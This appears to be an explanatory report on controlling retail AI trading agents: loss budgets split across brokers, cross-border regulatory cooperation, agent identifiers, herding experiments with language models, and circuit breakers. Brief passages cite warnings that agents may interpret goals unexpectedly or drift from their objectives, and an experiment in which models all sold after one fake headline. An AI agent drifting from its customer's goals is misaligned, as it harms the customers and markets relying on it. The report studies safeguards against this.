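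Under expiring authority, an agent can keep buying only if the customer regularly renews its permission. If the customer renews it for 12 hours at 9 pm and doesn't respond in the morning, the broker cancels the agent's pending orders and blocks purchases at 9 am. This is useful when the customer is ill or has lost their phone, but it does little about a problem at 3 am, when the authority is still valid.

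For the example account, the best default is probably to ban trading outside the regular session. Most trading happens during that session, and this account can usually wait until morning as safely as it can sit out a freeze. A customer who wants some overnight protection could let the agent sell small amounts within tight price limits. A crypto account that uses borrowed money needs spare collateral and a fixed routine for reducing its position overnight.

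### One budget across three brokers

Suppose the customer lives in Britain, budgets the $100,000 in dollars, and lets one agent trade through brokers in the United States, Germany and Japan. If each broker enforces a $2,000 daily loss limit, the agent can lose $6,000 in a day without breaching any limit, and no broker can see that the customer has lost three times the intended amount.

The simplest remedy is to divide the limit. If the American account holds $40,000 and the others $30,000 each, the customer could set limits of $800, $600 and $600. The total is always $2,000, even if the brokers never communicate. But the agent may have to stop in Germany while most of the American budget is unused.

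A more flexible method needs one party, here called the keeper, to hold the combined budget:

1. The keeper lends each broker $500 of the budget for 15 minutes and keeps $500 in reserve.
2. Each broker checks orders against its own $500, so it doesn't have to contact the keeper for every order.
3. A broker that needs more asks for part of the reserve, and one that needs less gives some back.
4. If the connection fails, the broker can use the rest of its $500 until the 15 minutes are up. After that, it accepts only sales.
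5. The keeper counts that broker's whole $500 as used until it hears from the broker again.

Without the last rule, the keeper might lend the German broker's $500 to the Japanese broker after the agent had already used it in Germany, and total use could reach $2,500. The time limit matters most when the customer lowers the budget or revokes the agent's authority during the outage, because the disconnected broker will stop buying within 15 minutes even without receiving the message.

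The agent shouldn't be the keeper, for the same reason that it shouldn't run its own pre-trade check. One of the brokers or an independent company could fill that role, as long as all three brokers refuse orders beyond the amount lent to them. Private customers don't seem to have such a service yet, so dividing the limit is the realistic choice for now.

Holding accounts in different currencies complicates the calculation of losses. At $1.20 to the euro, the German account's $30,000 is €25,000 and its $600 limit is €500. If the euro falls 3% against the dollar and fund prices stay the same, the account loses $900 in dollar terms, but the German broker, which keeps its accounts in euros, records no loss. The authorisation record should therefore state the budget's currency, the source of the exchange rate and how often the keeper updates the rate.

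The keeper also has to deal with old data. If the German broker reports its holdings with a 15-minute delay and prices have just fallen 3%, up to $900 of losses is missing from the combined figure. Japanese prices can be much older even when the feed is working, because the Tokyo exchange closes at 1:30 am New York time in winter. At 2 pm in New York, its latest price is more than 12 hours old. The keeper can't wait for a new price, so it should assume a fall in value and reserve budget for it.

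Transfers between brokers can set off a false alarm. While $20,000 is in transit from New York to Frankfurt, it appears in neither account, so the combined total seems to have fallen by more than the $8,000 drawdown limit. The ledger needs an entry for money in transit, with a deadline after which somebody investigates if the money hasn't arrived.

### Which authority can demand records or a stop

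Now suppose the German broker sends one of the agent's orders to an exchange in Japan, and the agent runs on an American company's model. Each party answers mainly to a different authority:

| Party | Country | Who can demand its records | Who can stop the trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Britain | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in an investigation | The customer, by revoking the agent's authority |
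| Broker | Germany | The financial supervisor, BaFin | The broker itself, or BaFin by ordering it to act |
| Venue | Japan | Japan's securities regulators | The exchange, by rejecting or cancelling orders |
| Model provider | United States | The SEC, by subpoena in a formal investigation | The provider, by cutting off access to the model |

If the Japanese exchange suspects manipulation, its regulator can't simply order the German broker to hand over the customer's name. It can ask for help under IOSCO's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, which dates from 2002 and has more than 120 signatories. The inquiry might go like this:

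1. The Japanese regulator explains its suspicion to BaFin and asks for the records of the trade and the customer's identity.
2. BaFin obtains them from the broker, along with the authorisation record if there is one.
3. The Japanese regulator asks the FCA to question the customer.
4. It asks the SEC to obtain whatever the American company kept of the agent's instructions.

The memorandum covers bank and brokerage records that let an investigator reconstruct a trade. It isn't legally binding, and an authority can refuse a request that would require it to break its country's law or would harm the public interest. A newer version, which fewer authorities have signed, adds telephone and internet records but excludes the content of messages. The most important evidence about an AI agent is often the message in which the customer asked it to do something.

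Cooperation between national authorities can work, but slowly. Navinder Sarao used a program to spoof futures on a Chicago exchange from his parents' house in London. British police arrested him at the request of the United States in April 2015, almost five years after his best-known trades, and his extradition took until November 2016.

The memorandum also covers sharing information, not halting trading, so in an emergency the exchange would have to stop the orders itself. A German retail broker probably reaches Tokyo through a local member firm, so the exchange may see only that firm's name. If nobody can pick out the agent's orders, blocking them could mean blocking every customer of the German broker.

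Privacy law can slow the inquiry further. European Union law allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area only on certain legal grounds, and a foreign regulator's demand doesn't automatically qualify. Since 2019 an arrangement between European and foreign securities regulators has provided safeguards for such transfers. China is stricter and bars firms there from giving securities records to a foreign regulator without official approval.

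Some of these delays are avoidable. A broker can keep its own copy of the agent's requests and receipts, so that one authority can obtain them from one firm. If the broker chose the model provider, it can also require the provider by contract to keep records and produce them on request. The broker usually has no such contract when a customer brings an outside agent, because it has no contract with that agent's provider at all.

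### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

In a 2024 report, the FSB called for authorities to share information and good practices on AI across borders (Mondo Visione, *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*). In June 2026 it published a consultation draft with 12 recommended practices, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft suggests giving each agent its own identifier, requiring a person to approve transactions above a certain value, and keeping audit trails of what agents do. It also suggests contracts that give firms the right to audit their AI providers and that state the countries where the providers will process data.

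The final version appeared on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened the parts about agents. The FSB now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warns instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports the FSB's further point that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

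Dropping the comparison with employees was sensible because a night-shift trader who sees something strange will usually hesitate or call someone, while an agent may keep trading at full speed unless a fixed rule stops it.

None of this is binding, and the draft states that following it doesn't excuse a firm from local law. Mondaq's legal analysis, *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, still expects it to influence supervisors and recommends it as a common baseline for firms operating in several countries. The industry wants it to remain voluntary. The Global Financial Markets Association asked the FSB to keep to broad principles and argued that authorities shouldn't turn its examples into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026).

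That flexibility suits a bank that has to satisfy regulators in twenty countries, but the three brokers in the example could all follow the guidance and still use three incompatible identifiers for the same agent. The guidance also covers only financial institutions, so it places no expectations on the customer or on an independent developer.

### A shared identifier and record format

Companies already have an international identifier, the legal entity identifier (LEI). It is a 20-character code for organisations that take part in financial transactions, and more than two million have one. In the example, an LEI could identify each of the brokers, the exchange and the model provider. It couldn't identify the customer, because the system generally excludes private individuals who aren't acting as a business, or the agent, because software isn't a legal entity.

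One proposal would be to combine the operator's LEI with a number for the agent and another for its version. The keeper of the combined budget could then match the agent's orders at all three brokers, and the Japanese exchange could block one agent instead of a whole broker. A regulator that found a fault in one version could search for other orders from that version.

The identifier would need a digital signature, since a dishonest program could copy another agent's number. Operators would also need rules on when they may issue a new identifier, or an agent with a bad record could reappear under a new number. Hobbyists who build their own agents have no legal entity identifier, so their broker would have to issue a code, as Indian brokers already tag orders from customers' programs. Using one number everywhere would also weaken privacy, because anyone with enough records could follow a person's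 trades across brokers. Each broker could instead see a different code that only the keeper and the regulators can link to the others.

A shared record format could start with a few fields: the agent's identifier, the hash of the authorisation record, the time in Coordinated Universal Time, the currency, the limit in force and the result of the check. This wouldn't require a new messaging system, because FIX, the format many brokers and exchanges use to send orders, can already name an algorithm as the maker of an investment decision. A detailed standard for the agent's reasoning and sources seems premature while developers still disagree about what to record.

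The history of the LEI suggests that good design alone won't get an agent identifier adopted. Many firms obtained an LEI only when European rules that took effect in 2018 barred investment firms from trading for organisations without one. Brokers have little reason to adopt an agent identifier on their own, because most of the benefit goes to regulators and to customers who use several brokers.

### Venues without an identifiable operator

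On some crypto exchanges, programs on a blockchain match the trades and hold the assets. A company may have written the programs and may run a website for them, but anyone can use them without the website. If the example agent trades there from its own wallet, the broker in the table of authorities is no longer involved, and perhaps the venue isn't either. There may then be no one who can supply a customer's name, reject an order or cancel a trade.

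Regulators have tried to find someone to hold responsible anyway. In 2023, IOSCO recommended that they look for the people who control or influence such a service. The same year, an American court ordered Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who ran a crypto trading service, to pay about $644,000 and take down its website. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had sued the group, serving the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum, and nobody appeared to defend it. An order like this can remove a website, but programs that no one can change will continue to run on the blockchain.

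European Union rules on crypto services exempt those that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. It is often unclear whether a service is exempt, because a small group may still be able to change its programs or collect its fees.

An agent could attach an identifier to its transactions, but a venue that accepts every valid transaction wouldn't check it, so the customer's protection has to come from the wallet's limited key. For most customers, it would be simpler to leave such venues off the authorisation record.

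## Halting trading when many agents act alike

The controls described so far protect one account at a time. Under most of them, the broker blocks purchases but still accepts sales when an agent has used up its budget or its prices are out of date. This is sensible for a single customer, but if thousands of accounts reach their limits together, the same rules remove buyers from a falling market and leave the sellers.

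### How safe accounts add up to a sell-off

Suppose 2,000 customers, each with $100,000 in similar share funds, set up their agents from the same template. Each agent sells $50,000 of the funds once the account is $8,000 below its highest point. Even accounts opened on different dates can reach this limit together, because the agents measure drawdown from roughly the same day for every account that was open at the market's last high.

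The sales total $100 million. If the funds normally trade $10 million a minute, ten minutes of ordinary trading arrives at once. Suppose buyers will take another $20 million of shares for each 1% the price falls. The price then has to fall 5%, and the average sale is about 2.5% below the starting price, which costs each customer about $1,250.

The lower price can push other accounts over their own limits. If b is the amount buyers will take for each 1% fall, and s is the further selling that each 1% fall sets off, then:

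Total fall = first fall / (1 − s / b)

If b is $20 million and s is $10 million, an initial fall of 5% grows to 10%. If s is $15 million, the same fall grows to 20%. Once s reaches $20 million, the price keeps falling until the sellers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive. Because s grows with the number of agents that share a rule, a market could absorb their selling easily for years and then become unable to after a modest increase in their number.

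The 2,000 agents' trades are correlated because the agents apply the same rule to the same prices, though they may have no information about each other. This differs from herding in the economist's sense, which means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders.

For now, retail agents manage too little money to do this to a popular fund. The $250 million that Robinhood's customers reportedly held in agent accounts is well under 0.1% of the value of American shares traded in a day. It would take far less selling to do this to a thinly traded crypto token.

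### Freezing, staggering and selling slowly

| Response to the drawdown signal | Selling that reaches the market | Cost to the customer | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | $100 million in about a minute | Poor prices | The fall triggers other accounts' limits |
| Freeze the account | None | The holdings may keep falling | Agents stop buying too, and may all sell when the freeze ends |
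| Wait a random time, up to an hour, then sell | About $1.7 million a minute | Some customers wait longer than others | The selling continues for an hour |
| Sell in equal slices over an hour | About $1.7 million a minute | Half the shares are unsold after 30 minutes | The selling continues for an hour |

Staggering can also mean giving accounts different drawdown limits. If the 2,000 limits are spread evenly between 6% and 10%, each further 1% fall makes 500 agents sell a total of $25 million. That exceeds the $20 million that buyers will take, so the selling pushes the price down further. Spreading the limits from 4% to 14% cuts these sales to $10 million, which is still enough to double any initial fall. A broker would therefore need a wide spread, which would give some customers limits they wouldn't have chosen.

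A limit meant to make a program sell slowly can fail if it is tied to trading volume. On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of share-index futures at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Volume rose as fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, during a crash in which American share indexes briefly lost several per cent.

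Limiting each agent to a share of trading volume may have no effect when there are many small agents. In the example market, an agent limited to 1% of volume could sell $100,000 a minute, which is twice what it has to sell. The broker is better placed to set the pace because it can add up all its customers' orders. If it capped their combined selling at 10% of normal volume, selling the $100 million would take 100 minutes. But a broker normally has a duty to get each customer a good result, and delaying a sale to protect the market may conflict with that duty. The authorisation record should therefore include the customer's agreement to such delays.

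A freeze is a sensible default for accounts without borrowing, and restarting them at staggered times would make it suitable for the market too. Leveraged accounts still need to reduce their positions earlier and gradually.

### Breeden's speech and Project Logos

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England discussed this risk in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech given on 30 June at a European Central Bank forum. She warned that agents which respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. She said that existing regulatory frameworks were not built with autonomous agents in mind. She argued that authorities have to consider whether the financial system can observe and contain what the agents do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

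Breeden listed three questions for simulations to explore: whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals, and whether the market needs guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when prices move by a set amount. A market-wide kill switch would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She described research and announced no policy. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reported that agents "may need tighter regulation", which is stronger than her statement that more sophisticated governance may be needed.

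Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that firms were not yet using agentic tools in ways that posed systemic risk, but warned that this could change rapidly, according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, and Breeden replied that it was already testing for herding that could amplify sell-offs.

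Few customers would choose an agent with public goals built in unless everyone had to. In the example, one customer's $50,000 is 0.05% of the selling, so a customer whose agent waits for the market's sake bears the whole cost of waiting and gets almost none of the benefit.

The simulations Breeden mentioned include *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. Conventional algorithms can also sell together, so a new safeguard for AI agents is easier to justify if the agents turn out to be worse than those algorithms.

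BIS also plans to identify what makes the models' decisions correlated, test whether stress strengthens the correlation, and try interventions. It has promised a proof of concept and a report. At the end of August, BIS still listed the project as ongoing on the project's page, and it doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment suggests that language models herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier study of 32 finance professionals in London, with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon in place of the professionals. In the experiment, eight traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Following the signal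 means buying when it is good and selling when it is bad.

In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following the private signal is always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the party setting the price doesn't know whether there is any news, so the price adjusts slowly and copying others can be profitable. The models still followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

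Their independence was partly a mistake. In one round the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales, and a model with a bad signal bought anyway. It reasoned that a bad signal left a 30% chance of a value of 100, so the asset was worth 30. But the earlier sales were evidence too. Combining the bad signal with the probability implied by the price gives:

100 × (0.3 × 0.1552) / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 7

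The model therefore paid about twice what the asset was worth on the evidence.

When Hansen and Lee changed the prompt to tell the models when following the crowd was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. This matters because a firm trading real money will tune its agents for profit.

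More worryingly, a small change to the labels, with red for good news and green for bad, led the models to trade against their signals in about a quarter of decisions. All these errors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved as before. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all have made the same mistake at the same time without copying one another.

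Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied a different danger, the rush to leave an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can act. Those who redeem early receive 1. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, which hurts everyone who stays. If W investors redeem and θ measures the strength of the fund's investments, each investor who stays receives:

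2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if 29 do. An investor should therefore stay only if they expect fewer than 20 others to redeem. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay.

The researchers compared Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, with language-model investors. The Q-learning programs trained over 500,000 rounds. The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, which reasoned from a written description.

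| Situation | Q-learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fund clearly weak or clearly strong | All make the right choice | All make the right choice |
| Fund in between | All switch together at about θ = 0.56 | Split, because they expect different things of the others |
| Fund may fail and pay nothing | Far too many redeem, even from strong funds | Almost unchanged |
| Each investor sees a slightly different estimate of θ | Too many redeem when estimates are noisy | Most settle on the same sensible threshold |

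After a few total losses, the learning programs stopped taking the risk, so they never learned that staying usually paid. The language models avoided that error but were harder to predict. Identical copies still disagreed in the middle range, even with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. So agents built on one model don't always act alike, although these copies did whenever the right answer was clear. An alarming headline may make the right answer seem clear even if the headline is false. In Wang and Saxena's test, described earlier, models from three different companies all sold their whole position after one fake headline.

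An agent's instructions can matter as much as the model it runs on. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated share market with a working order book, in which prompts gave agents different roles. "Value investors" bought below their estimate of a share's worth and sold above it, while "momentum traders" gave more weight to recent price changes. The market could produce realistic prices or bubbles, depending on the mix of agents. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost money, so a popular prompt template such as "sell after an 8% drawdown" could cause correlated trading even among agents built on different models. Lopez-Lira also warns that many agents built on similar models could respond alike and make a market less stable.

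### What laboratory markets cannot show

A regulator can't tell from these experiments how many real accounts would sell at the same moment. That depends on how much money agents control, how many share a template or a news source, and how much they borrow. Hansen and Lee's traders each received a separate signal, whereas 2,000 retail agents may read the same article. The study therefore provides little evidence about the example at the start of this section, and Hansen and Lee state that they didn't study the effect of everyone using similar models.

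The simulated traders also take turns, so they can't race to sell first. They have no broker to freeze their accounts and no exchange to halt the market, so the experiments can't show whether a particular halt would help. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. A newer model might make fewer mistakes but copy others whenever copying is profitable.

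Real markets also contain people and conventional algorithms, which might buy what the agents sell. Human approval doesn't necessarily make agents' trades less alike. According to the McCombs School of Business's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the hedge fund Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve suggested trades. If managers at ten funds approve the same suggestion on the same morning, their orders will still be alike.

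### Existing halts and their trigger levels

| Market | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US, whole share market | S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | 15 minutes at each of the first two levels (none from 3:25 pm); the rest of the day at 20% |
| US, single large share or many ETFs | Price stays at a limit, usually 5% from its recent average, for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |
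| India, whole share market | Main index moves 10%, 15% or 20% | A pause that depends on the time of day; the rest of the day at 20% |
| European Union | Each venue sets its own levels | A halt, or an auction that collects orders for a few minutes |
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 index moved 5% or 7% | 15 minutes at 5%; the rest of the day at 7% |

The $100 million sale might trigger the pause for each fund, but it wouldn't trigger the American market-wide halt, because a 5% fall in a few funds hardly moves the S&P 500. Pauses can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, many in ETFs. Traders couldn't value a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading, and several funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

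A pause helps if it gives buyers time to arrive. During the crash of May 2010, the Chicago futures exchange's system stopped trading in the main share-index contract for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. Agents' own controls could undo this benefit. If brokers refuse purchases whenever the last price is more than a minute old, a five-minute pause will stop every agent from buying but still let them enter sales. The check should detect an official pause and let agents place buy orders with a price limit in the auction that reopens trading.

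Crypto has no market-wide halt. In October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed roughly $19 billion of leveraged positions within about a day.

### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On 4 January 2016 the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell 5%, which halted trading for 15 minutes. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January the fall went from 5% to 7% in less than two minutes of trading, and the market was open for about 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

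Investors who fear being locked in sell before a trading halt, which brings it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an agent has $50,000 of shares to sell and expects a 50% chance of a halt, after which prices would be 3% lower. Waiting costs $750 on average, so the agent does better by selling now, even for $500 less. If thousands of agents make the same calculation, the halt becomes almost certain. The fund game in *Ex Machina* has the same structure, because investors gain by leaving early when enough others are about to leave.

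China's experience is hard to interpret because investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The American record is also mixed. On 27 October 1997, under earlier rules, the Dow Jones index took about five hours to fall 350 points, which triggered the first trading halt. After trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in under half an hour, and the market closed for the day.

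In the United States in March 2020, by contrast, the 7% halt stopped trading on four days and the market never reached the 13% level. On 16 March the index fell by 12%, close enough that a strong magnet effect could have pulled it to 13%. A review by exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The distance between levels may explain part of the difference, since the first two American levels are six percentage points apart and China's were two points apart.

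AI agents could strengthen the effect because they can recalculate the distance to a halt every few seconds. Keeping the trigger secret would prevent this, but it would leave every investor unsure when trading might stop. Widely spaced trigger levels and short auctions seem safer. Anand and colleagues recommend halts that work whatever type of AI is trading, though they don't propose trigger levels. They also want regulators to collect data on the types of AI in use.

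### Could a halt apply to AI agents alone?

An exchange couldn't reliably halt AI agents' trading today, because orders from customers' agents often aren't labelled as coming from agents. Brokers know which orders arrive through their connection for agents, so an exchange or regulator could send them a signal to block those orders. The block would miss orders from agents that use a customer's password, and orders that customers type in by hand at an AI assistant's suggestion.

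Even a perfectly targeted halt could make matters worse. In both cases below, the market starts with $16 million of sell orders and $10 million of buy orders a minute:

| Orders per minute | Agents are net sellers | Agents are net buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' sales and purchases | $6 million and $3 million | $6 million and $7 million |
| Everyone else's sales and purchases | $10 million and $7 million | $10 million and $3 million |
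| Excess selling before the halt | $6 million | $6 million |
| Excess selling after the halt | $3 million | $7 million |

An authority that counted only the agents' sales would see $6 million in both cases and might stop them in the wrong one. It also needs their purchases, totalled across brokers and updated about every minute. No regulator seems to collect this figure for retail agents, but brokers could start reporting it long before anyone decided on a halt.

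Halting only agents would also treat customers unequally, because those who trade by hand could sell while those who use agents waited. Letting agent users place orders themselves during the halt would help those who were awake, but the selling might then resume by hand.

A targeted halt is most justified when a single model is faulty. The company that runs the model could stop it by cutting off access, without knowing which exchange received any order. But if a popular model accidentally goes offline during a market crash, every agent that depends on it also stops choosing trades at once, including those about to buy and those managing borrowed positions.
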